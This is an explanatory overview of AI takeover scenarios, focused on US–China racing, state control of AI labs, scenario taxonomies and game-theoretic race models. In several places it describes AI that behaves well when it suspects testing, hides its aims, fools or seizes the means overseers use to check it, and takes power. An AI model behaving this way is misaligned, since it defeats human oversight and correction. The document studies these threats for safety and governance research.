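# Geopolitical racing and state involvement in misaligned AI takeover scenarios

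## What do racing and state involvement mean in an AI takeover scenario?

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals that people would reject make the most important decisions about the future. No takeover has happened, so people who study the possibility write scenarios, which are step-by-step stories about who builds what, who decides what, and where human control weakens. Much of the plot in recent scenarios comes from politics, as the United States and China compete to reach very capable AI first and governments oversee, direct or absorb the companies that develop it.

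A hypothetical case shows how racing and state involvement fit together. A company has trained a model that now does most of its research programming. Its safety team notices that the model behaves better when it has reason to think it is being tested, and cannot tell whether this is a harmless quirk or concealment. Finding out would take four months, during which the company would go back to an older, weaker model. According to an intelligence briefing, the nearest foreign rival is two months behind. The chief executive, the head of safety and two government officials, one from the defence ministry, meet to decide whether to stop. They expect the rival to catch up about halfway through the investigation if they do, but continuing would mean handing more work to a model they have reason to doubt. In the online scenario AI 2027, the outcome depends on a roughly similar meeting.

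### Misaligned, untrusted, deployed

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. First, developers train a model with rewards that only approximate what they want, so a capable model may find unintended ways to collect them. Second, training rewards a model's behaviour, but the reasons for that behaviour remain largely unknown. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it.

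A misaligned AI could harm people without malice, as a side effect of using up resources they need. It could also seek power without valuing power for itself, because resources and survival help with almost any goal. This is the usual explanation of how misalignment could lead to takeover, but how often it would do so is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, which found that the evidence doesn't justify extreme confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

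The model in the invented case is untrusted, meaning its developers have unresolved evidence or doubts about whether it is aligned. It may be perfectly aligned, in which case a four-month investigation would give up the lead for no benefit. The decision-makers don't know whether it is aligned, so they have to act on their doubts, and most of the argument about racing concerns what people do in that position.

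Deployment means putting a model to real work. External deployment gives customers, armies or government offices access to it. Internal deployment keeps it inside the company, where it may write code, run experiments or help train its successor. The distinction matters because many companies' safety policies centre on tests before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, criticises that approach as inadequate. In the invented case, the decision is entirely about internal deployment, and the public might not learn of it for months.

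### Three contests under one name

A race here is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears that the other will reach a decisive AI capability first. Writers often use the word for several contests at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines its category of competitive dynamics as a race among "AI developers or state-like actors". That definition is reasonable for a broad survey, but it combines contests that differ in what the winner gains and how they could end.

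Companies race each other for customers, investors and scarce researchers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective action problem. One company cuts safety spending, the others match it to keep their places, and all end up spending less than they would prefer while their relative positions hardly change. A domestic government can, in principle, prevent this by binding every company to the same rule. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes inspections, common safety standards and the sharing of windfall profits among its options.

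States race each other for security and influence. Commercial rivals can appeal to a regulator or a court, but no authority can impose a common rule on states such as the US and China. A state that wants a rival to slow down therefore has to get the rival to agree and then find a way to check that it complies.

States also race through companies, as most recent takeover scenarios depict. A government that owns no AI laboratory may still treat the laboratories on its soil as national assets. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) considers one form of this, in which a state cuts off foreign access to AI that its commercial sector normally provides. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) points out that AI companies, in turn, already make geopolitical decisions that people normally assume belong to states, and that states have an incentive to remove barriers to national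 power. Relying on governments to slow their own companies down then becomes much less effective, because they have come to see the companies' speed as a national strength.

One meeting can involve all three contests. The chief executive may worry mostly about a local competitor while the defence official worries about a foreign government, and both will talk about "the race" as if they meant the same thing.

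### What makes a race intense

Race intensity is how strongly the fear of losing affects decisions. It depends on the gap between the rivals, what each expects to lose, and how little they trust each other.

The gap, or lead, is the leader's advantage over the next developer, usually given in months. A larger gap gives the leader more time for caution. A company that is a year ahead can spend four months on an investigation and stay in first place, but a company that is two months ahead would lose first place by doing the same. The people deciding have only an estimate of the gap, and a rival reported to be two months behind may be five months behind, or already ahead without having shown it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal study of whether rival AI firms could sustain an agreement to pace themselves, a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a lag.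 The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it becomes to break the agreement.

The stakes of an AI race depend on what people think winning means. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates a military victory from an economic one, which it likens to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. Losing an economic race leaves a country poorer, while losing a military one might leave it facing a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to dominate all others. Some writers think that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would confer exactly that. Others doubt it. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and that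 others expect espionage to erode any lead. The sceptics may well be right, but that would calm the race only if governments believed them. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

When rival states distrust each other, a promise to slow AI development carries less weight because neither side can readily confirm that the other has kept it. Existing measures of AI capability are imprecise, whereas planes and missiles are easy to count. This uncertainty feeds what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look like threats to another. Government involvement in AI can be such a step. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, raises the concern that each government will take the other's growing control over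 its AI companies as proof of militarisation.

None of these factors alone makes a race intense. Two close allies might stay level for years without much alarm because neither expects to suffer if the other wins, and a country far enough ahead of its enemy could pause without much risk of being overtaken. In the invented case, the pressure comes from a short lead, high stakes and deep suspicion together. A scenario that mentions only "an arms race" doesn't show which of them is driving the decision.

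A race that exists mainly in people's heads can have many of the effects of a real one, because people act on what they believe. A government that wrongly concludes its rival is racing may speed up, and the rival may notice and speed up in response. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of a race narrative as well as those of an actual race, and lists corner-cutting on safety among the dangers. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also treats the arms-race story as a source of new risk.

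Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and to a significant extent remains one. He says the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) is mainly between American companies, and that some of those who promote the story of a US–China race profit from it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) supports this last point by tracing how companies link foreign rivalry to their requests for lighter rules at home. Whether he is right about China is an empirical question. If he is, better information could do much to relieve the pressure to race, but if both governments truly mean to win, it would only show each how close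 the other is.

### A ladder of state involvement

State involvement means any government role in AI development. "Nationalisation" is the wrong word for most of it. In a takeover scenario, the useful question is who can decide whether to keep running a model that may be misaligned. The seven roles below cover most cases and are ordered roughly by how much say they give a government.

| Role | Plain example | Who decides whether a doubtful model keeps running |
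|---|---|---|
| Customer | A ministry buys a chatbot for its clerks. | The company |
| Regulator | A law obliges the company to report its safety tests. | The company, within the rules |
| Security partner | An intelligence agency helps to guard the model against theft. | The company, with officials watching |
| Joint manager | Officials sit on a committee that must approve large training runs. | Company and government together |
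| Director under emergency powers | A minister orders the company to serve the army before other customers. | The government, on whatever the order covers |
| Owner | The state buys out the shareholders and appoints the board. | The government's appointees |
| Military command | Officers run the project at a closed site. | The chain of command |

The invented meeting sits at about the fourth rung of the ladder of state involvement. Soft nationalization usually refers to the middle of the ladder, where a government directs private companies through contracts, security rules, emergency powers or joint management without taking ownership. A government that is only a customer can also reach this level if it buys enough to set the terms. Security-state control means that military and intelligence bodies control development, with secrecy and clearances. It concerns which part of government is in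 charge, so a civilian ministry could own a laboratory outright without it.

Governments do not move through levels of involvement in AI one at a time. The Cairo Review describes formal seizure as the outer edge of a continuum on which what matters is who has custody of the model, who can authorise its release and who has the final right to decide. The comments on *Soft Nationalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguish owning frontier AI from controlling it. Computing power is one means of control without ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) imagines a government concentrating so much of it in a single project that nobody outside could train a leading model, which would effectively ban others from doing so without literally nationalising any company.

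Governments also differ in how they direct private companies. In the United States the main emergency power is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The newsletter writer jhallard observes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the government usually redirects industry by making the desired work profitable, and less often by issuing orders. In China, according to The Cairo Review, the state has less need to own a private laboratory because it can steer one through procurement, licensing, administrative guidance and its allocation of computing power. A US company and a Chinese company with the same legal status may therefore be under quite different degrees of state control.

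### What a scenario can show, and how frameworks sort them

A scenario is a story with explicit assumptions. Writing one means filling in steps that a general argument can skip, which lets readers dispute them individually. For example, a writer who claims that racing leads to takeover has to explain why the head of safety lost the argument in a meeting and why nobody switched the model off the following month.

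A takeover scenario describes a possible course of events, not necessarily a likely one, so it is not a forecast. Adding detail can make a scenario more convincing, but it also makes it less probable. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the power of five), even though each step seems likely. Takeover may still be likely by other routes, which this calculation doesn't cover. Scenarios aren't evidence either, since ten stories in which rivalry ends in disaster may end that way only because their writers shared an assumption or had read one another's work.

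A classification framework makes such scenarios comparable by coding them, which means giving each one a value on a fixed set of variables. The choice of variables matters a great deal, as the treatment of racing shows. The expert survey lists competitive dynamics as a risk in its own right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats race dynamics as an amplifier that operates independently of any particular failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a separate entry for geopolitical risk, which it codes on seven dimensions. It codes intent as "unintentional", the kind of effect as "second-order", and three of the other dimensions as "variable". The pathway in that entry ends in war between states, so a scenario in which the same rivalry led to an AI takeover would not clearly fit there.

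The invented case would be fairly easy to code. The lead is two months, the stakes are military, distrust is high, and the government is a joint manager. The world is multipolar, meaning that several AI projects have comparable power, rather than unipolar, with a single dominant project or system. But these values leave out the order of events and people's reasons for acting. Unless the framework had a variable for what the race changed, the values would be the same even if the chief executive would have kept the model running for revenue without a foreign rival.

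## How did the older frameworks treat rival states?

In September 2021 Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin published *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. They compared seven recent stories about how AI might take control, because they had found it hard to tell how such stories related to one another or what each assumed. A sequel the same month, *Investigating AI takeover scenarios*, looked at the social and technical conditions that each story needs. Neither post treats rival states or government control as a separate variable, but both mention states, as do most of the works they draw on.

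### Seven stories and three variables

Many people know the "brain in a box" story, in which a single AI suddenly becomes superintelligent, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote three of the other stories: the two parts of *What failure looks like* (2019) and *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). Andrew Critch wrote two more, Production Web and Flash Economy, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The last is by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027.

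Clarke and Martin found that three variables were enough to tell these takeover scenarios apart. Speed is whether AI capabilities jump much faster than past progress would suggest. Uni/multipolarity is whether one AI system takes over or many do. Alignment covers which unwanted goals the systems pursue, and whether those goals come from a wrong training target (outer misalignment) or arise during training regardless of the target (inner misalignment).

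| Scenario | What happens | Speed | AI systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One AI becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over. | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash Economy | Several AIs come to run most industry within months and divide the Earth between them. | Fast | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs that pursue easily measured targets gradually come to steer society. | Slow | Many | Outer |
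| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | AIs learn to make things look good to their overseers, and finally seize the means by which people check. | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Automated companies maximise output until they use up what people need to live. | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | AIs that want influence behave well until a crisis leaves society unable to stop them. | Slow | Many | Inner |
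| Soft takeoff to decisive strategic advantage | AI spreads through the economy, then one system pulls ahead and defeats the rest. | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

Three of the rows have identical values. Clarke and Martin distinguish them by how far the training target is from what people want. The mismatch is mildest in Part 1 of *What failure looks like* and worst in Production Web.

Clarke and Martin list six more variables. Two of these, how agentic the AIs are and how general their abilities are, take the same value in all seven stories. Three others cover how the takeover becomes irreversible, how similar the AI systems are to one another, and whether they cooperate or fight. The last, competitive pressures, comes closest to covering racing. They define it as the extent to which incentives to build or deploy dangerous systems, in order to stay competitive, cause or worsen the catastrophe.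 A firm afraid of losing customers and a government afraid of losing a war would both raise the value, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. The post's summary table omits competitive pressures because it has columns only for the three deciding variables.

States appear in Clarke and Martin's descriptions of individual scenarios. For part 1 of Christiano's story, they give an international race as one possible reason people keep deploying AI despite warnings. In Flash Economy, any state that tries to slow down soon falls behind economically. Clarke and Martin consider competition fairly unimportant in the brain-in-a-box story, but say an earlier race might have led the developer to skimp on safety.

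### Competitive pressure in the sequel

In a slow scenario, losing control takes years, with visible accidents along the way, so the writer has to explain why companies and governments carried on. The usual explanation is strong competitive pressure, which is why the sequel gives competition more space. Fast scenarios don't need this explanation because nobody has time to respond if an AI becomes superintelligent almost overnight.

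The sequel compares the stories on four characteristics: competitive pressures, the crucial decisions (identifiable human choices that lead to the takeover), the abilities an AI needs to seize control, and the "hackability" of alignment, meaning how far developers can correct misbehaviour with successive patches. Clarke and Martin give several reasons to expect strong competitive pressure. AI would be so profitable that developers would be tempted to cut corners on safety checks. It might bring an unchallengeable military advantage even at an early stage, giving states an extra incentive to get it first. People who profit from the systems would have the money and motive to weaken regulation. The danger might also be hard to see, either because life was improving by most measures or because the AIs hid their aims.

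The sequel therefore includes military rivalry between states as one contributor to a single overall pressure. Governments appear less often in the crucial decisions. Most entries, such as choosing to develop the AI, automating on a large scale or responding badly to warning signs, name no actor. The exception is Kokotajlo's story, where "a government or research group" centralises research and gains a strong lead, and the pressure is a race. Clarke and Martin think the leading project would probably be seeking military or economic dominance. Of the stories in the two posts, this one is closest to the plot of recent scenarios. But its entry doesn't separate a state project from a private laboratory, so the comparison can't show whether government control made any difference.

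Clarke and Martin also invented new scenarios by varying the four characteristics. In one, Automated War, countries hand armies of drones, weapons factories and surveillance to AI systems that pursue their operators' goals fairly well. The systems are bad at modelling one another and at predicting whether they would win a fight. They slide into arms races and then into wars that they have already committed to and their operators can't call off. The scenario requires governments to automate military command, and it probably requires a race. Clarke and Martin could therefore produce a story about rival states by increasing the military part of competitive pressure, which suggests that their scheme could cover states even though it did not single them out.

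The competitive-pressure ratings are shaky. In the first post, Clarke and Martin reason that *Another (outer) alignment failure story* probably needs somewhat stronger pressure than part 1 of *What failure looks like*, or else faster progress, to explain why people don't stop even though accidents are more visible. In the sequel they rate its pressure as weaker, because people in that story coordinate more on fixing mistakes. Each inference is reasonable, but they point in opposite directions. Both work backwards from the disaster to the amount of pressure that would account for it, and neither starts from facts about the competitors, such as how many there are or how large a lead one of them has.

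The sequel offers two comparisons for whether pressure could ever be strong enough to make people deploy AI that they knew might be catastrophic. States acquired nuclear weapons and then mostly refrained from using them, which suggests that people can hold back from a technology that is dangerous enough. Climate change suggests the opposite. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI the sequel quotes, notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and that governments gave it high-level attention from the late 1960s, yet emissions remain an unsolved problem. Clarke and Martin think AI would resemble the nuclear case only if a smaller disaster had already set a precedent, harm followed quickly on a bad decision, and everyone were sure beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. A model that its developers merely distrust would meet none of these conditions.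 Both comparisons are largely about governments dealing with one another, so the sequel uses the behaviour of states as evidence about a variable whose definition doesn't mention them.

### Who competes in the stories

Kaj Sotala's work on "disjunctive" risks, where any one of many separate routes would be enough to cause catastrophe, was among the sources for the sequel. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, objected that most discussion followed one storyline, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. In his alternatives, the creators might release the AI themselves or put it in charge of a corporation. The competition in his account is mainly economic. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, expected the incentive to develop AI and hand control to it to grow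 as AI systems made up more of the economy. He considered some motives outside business. According to Clarke and Martin, people might also release an AI for crime, terrorism or ideology, or as a last-ditch act of mutual destruction.

Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* covers how large an advantage an AI might gain, when it might turn against humanity, how it might become dangerously capable, how it might gain autonomy and how many AIs there might be. A government could be involved in any of these, but none of them is about who runs the AI project.

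Christiano's stories contain more international politics. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, some states try to slow down, but Christiano expects that they would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", so rivalry makes it hard for any country to slow down on its own. In part 2, AI systems that want influence wait until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Christiano's first example of when this might happen is a conflict between states. He also imagines automated institutions ignoring an order from military leaders. Throughout, governments use AI, try to regulate it and lose control of it, but they don't direct the companies that build it. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* assumes that society handles AI more competently than Christiano expects and that alignment is harder, so the technical problem plays a larger part in the failure.

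In Critch's Production Web scenario, companies compete to produce faster. Software takes over management, companies that automate less fall behind, and eventually a network of automated companies trades largely within itself. In one version, countries also compete, and some loosen their rules to attract the automated companies. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or become less important. By the time officials hear calls to shut the companies down, they would have to fight a civil war to do it.

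Clarke and Martin left out Flash War, another story in Critch's post. In it, countries A and B each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, human officers retaliate based on the systems' reports. Country A's system malfunctions, and everyone dies in the war that follows. Critch treats the practice of deterring threats with threats as an essential cause, alongside the malfunction. No AI with unwanted goals ends up in charge, so this isn't a takeover by Clarke and Martin's definition. The definition is reasonable, but it excluded the story in which rival states matter most.

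Critch also gives a theoretical reason to pay less attention to particular competitors. A "robust agent-agnostic process" tends towards the same result whichever people or organisations carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant: if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person walks back to them. If competition to produce works this way, aligning one AI system or closing one company wouldn't prevent the disaster, and it would hardly matter which company automated first. The argument is more convincing for thousands of companies than for two great powers. If only two states could build a decisive AI, the race might end because one chose to stop or the two reached an agreement, so a classification that left out who they were would lose something important.

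Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made racing an explicit premise in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a powerful model called Alex. One of her assumptions, which she calls "racing forward", is that AI companies will try hard to train the most powerful models they can and won't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. The assumption covers only what companies do, so their motive could be profit, fear of another company, or pressure from a government worried about China. She then argues about what training would produce if companies behaved this way. Readers who think a company or its government would pause can reject her conclusion without disputing her claims about training. Much later writing about the US–China race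 can be read as an attempt to explain why companies would behave as she assumes.

### War as a separate catastrophe

The expert survey behind some of Clarke and Martin's figures included states, but in a category of their own. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran it in August 2020 and reported it in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Earlier expert surveys, which Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reviews, had mostly tried to estimate how likely a catastrophe was. Carlier and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate which kind it had been. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

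The survey's options were a "Superintelligence" takeover by a single AI, the two parts of *What failure looks like*, war, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios". The survey defined war as a conflict between humans that developments in AI had made worse. People's deliberate actions had to be the immediate cause, and the conflict had to be one that would not have been catastrophic without AI. It referred respondents to the political scientist Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for further detail.

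The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios, including war, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". A comment under Clarke and Martin's first post gives averages of 16 per cent for superintelligence, 18 and 16 per cent for the two parts of *What failure looks like*, 26 per cent for war and misuse together, and 25 per cent for everything else. The comment doesn't give separate figures for war and misuse, and the combined figure is hard to reconcile with the survey write-up, which puts the average for every scenario between 15 and 25 per cent. Respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

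These figures show that many researchers took war made worse by AI about as seriously as any single takeover scenario. They provide much less information about rivalry as a cause of takeover. For example, fear of China might lead an American company to keep using a model it distrusts, and the model might then seize power. A respondent who thought this the most likely catastrophe would have put it under "Superintelligence" or part 2 of *What failure looks like*, and the results would not show that a race contributed. Some respondents may have put such a case under "other scenarios", but the write-up doesn't describe those answers in detail.

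### States in Bostrom and Dafoe

Earlier writers on AI risk did consider states. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains much more about them than the brain-in-a-box story does. He expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a sudden leap in capability. He thought a powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects by theft, bribery, threats or conquest. He examined the gaps between leaders and followers in past technology races, such as the four years between the first American and the first Soviet atomic bomb, to judge whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

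Bostrom also described how a race might make AI less safe, drawing on a formal model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. His example of a race driven by mistaken fear is the Allies, who probably built the atomic bomb faster because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one. How far competitors put speed before safety depends on how close the race is, how many of them there are, how much their aims overlap, and what they believe about all of this. Most of what a classification would need to describe a race was in print seven years before Clarke and Martin's posts. Clarke and Martin note that the book features many other scenarios, but for their comparison they used only its account of how an AI would seize power, which is in a different part of the book from the discussion of races.

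Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made international politics a central subject. Dafoe was concerned that states and companies racing for a strategic advantage would cut corners on safety, and that AI might destabilise relations between great powers. With Remco Zwetsloot, he introduced the idea of "structural risk", the danger that arises from actors' positions relative to one another, even if nobody misuses AI and no system malfunctions. Critch drew on this idea to explain Flash War.

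### Why the classification left them out

Rival states received less attention in the classification schemes than in the wider literature. Bostrom and Dafoe discussed them at length. The stories portrayed them as countries that fell behind, regulators that failed, and armies whose conflict gave the AIs an opportunity, but rarely as builders or managers of the AI that took over. Clarke and Martin's tables included even less about states, because they merged states into competitive pressures and had no variable for a government's role in the project.

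The purpose of the tables partly explains how they treated rival states. Clarke and Martin wanted the smallest set of variables that would separate seven existing stories, and a factor that most of the stories treat vaguely can't do that. They also defined takeover separately from war, as the survey had. They said that forecasting governments' and companies' crucial decisions was too difficult, so they instead counted how many would have to go wrong. The survey likewise covered only what might go wrong and left out interventions, where governments would most naturally have appeared.

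The work was also divided between fields. Critch complained in 2021 that social scientists and humanities scholars were doing most of the work on risks that arise from processes rather than individual agents, while technical AI risk researchers paid them too little attention. People who wrote takeover stories and people who studied great powers read some of the same works but were trying to answer different questions.

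A reader in September 2021 already had evidence of rivalry between the United States and China. China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in March 2021 a US national security commission on AI had urged the government to win the technology competition with China. It was harder to foresee how central a few private companies would be to that rivalry. ChatGPT was still fourteen months away, and the United States did not impose its sweeping controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China until October 2022.

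The seven stories were also mostly about AI that companies and governments had deployed across the economy, or about a single system that escaped or that its makers released. Neither kind of story closely matched the case of a developer using a possibly misaligned model for its own research, out of public view and with government officials involved.

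## Why would a race lead a developer to deploy a model it does not trust?

Cotra's argument assumed that AI companies would race forward. Other researchers have tried to derive that behaviour from the competitors' situation using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models have a few competitors, who all want to win and to avoid a disaster, and a few numbers for things such as the size of the lead. The models show how a well-informed developer could decide to run a system it has good reason to doubt, and what would have to change for it to stop, but they do not forecast what a real company or government will do.

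### How a short lead limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Later authors treat this model as the foundation of research on AI races, and Bostrom drew on it in *Superintelligence*.

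A team that builds a safe AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by dropping precautions. It does best to go only just below that level, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI turns out to be safe, for an expected payoff of (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader unless

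s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s.

Rearranging gives es ≤ Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ ≥ e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, but they explain the laggard's reasoning in a sentence instead of using algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and the highest enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses s = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, the leader can afford s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. The formula gives these results for other leads:

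| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0% |

A leader that insists on more safety can lose the race. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1 again, if the leader holds out for s = 0.5, the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster would then be about 70 per cent, which is better for the world than 80 per cent. But the leader's payoff would drop from 0.2 to zero, because it counts the rival's success as a disaster. So the leader cuts its precautions to get back in front, the laggard cuts its own in response, and they continue until the laggard has none left to cut. This happens even though everyone in the model knows the exact risk and nobody is careless or greedy in any ordinary sense.

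The invented case from the start roughly fits this arithmetic. Full safety would take the company four months and its lead is two months, much as in AI 2027, so Δ is about 0.5. If the officials think a foreign victory would be as bad as losing control of the AI, the company can complete only half of the investigation. If they think it would be half as bad, the company can complete the whole investigation, because the rival would no longer have enough to gain from overtaking the company by cutting corners. The fit is rough because s = 0 makes a disaster certain in the model, while skipping the investigation would not. Still, the case shows how much the investigation depends on the officials' opinion of the rival, which the safety team cannot test.

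### More teams and better information

For larger groups, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When µ is close to 0, the only stable outcome is that nobody takes any precautions. They then compare three situations. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last, every team knows everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

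| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams nearly always makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

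Knowing more about the race can make teams less safe. A team that knows nothing about its position has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut its precautions to match. Armstrong and colleagues found that total ignorance was the safest case throughout. When enmity and µ are both low, though, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. They also note that secrecy makes trust, and so agreement, harder to achieve.

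Later work finds that information about a rival can raise or lower the risk, depending on what a state learns. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point to earlier models in which a state that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability and too little into safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. In their own model, states cut safety drastically when they discover that the race is close. They still find public information less risky than private information overall, unless a small advantage in performance is nearly enough to guarantee victory. Arms control inspections also give each side information about the other, so they might calm both governments if they found a large gap but alarm them if they found a gap of two months.

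### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader who knows its rival's capability always wins, so the laggard can only threaten to be reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the laggard carry out that threat. Two states learn about a risky technology over time, and in each period either can deploy it or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, which is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster, or a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1, and losing reduces a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1, so both would rather lose than have a disaster. A state that waits long enough to master the technology can use it without risk, unless its rival ends the race first.

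They compare it to a running race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those hopelessly behind give up, so a runner who is behind but still in contention has the strongest reason to take a short cut. The race is therefore most dangerous when the laggard is hostile and its second-best technology is still good enough to win. If that laggard catches up, the risk falls, because it can get the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win by cutting corners, the laggard waits, and the risk rises as the gap closes.

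Besides wanting to win, the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. A safety team that doubts its own model might accept that argument, because the model may still be safer than the one a desperate rival is about to use. The reasoning is valid in the formal model, where each side can see how much the other knows, but it would be just as persuasive to a company that had misread its rival.

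Safety improvements can also raise the overall chance of disaster. In one of the worked examples, enmity is low (e = 0.3) and each deployment of a state's most powerful version carries some chance of disaster. When that chance is above about 20 per cent, both states avoid the most powerful version. When it is below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage, and the overall risk can be higher than before the improvement. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they have better brakes. Stafford and colleagues find it weaker between bitter enemies, who are already using the dangerous version, so making it safer reduces the risk. On this account, sharing safety methods across a hostile border is more likely to reduce the risk than sharing partial fixes between moderately friendly states that are still avoiding the dangerous version.

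Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and, in return, the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the prize for being ahead is large, the bargain can prevent a race only for certain sizes of the gap between them.

States have knowingly accepted this kind of risk before. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he worried about "something foolish down the chain of command". They also cite the 1945 test of the first atomic bomb, which went ahead although some physicists had worried since 1942 that it might ignite the atmosphere. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the Allies' race against a German bomb can't fully explain the decision to go ahead.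 A developer that has spent years working towards a deployment may likewise have reasons to proceed even after the race has ended.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Whether two governments could agree to stop depends largely on what one would gain by racing while the other held back. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will. Many people instead assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer both holding back to both racing.

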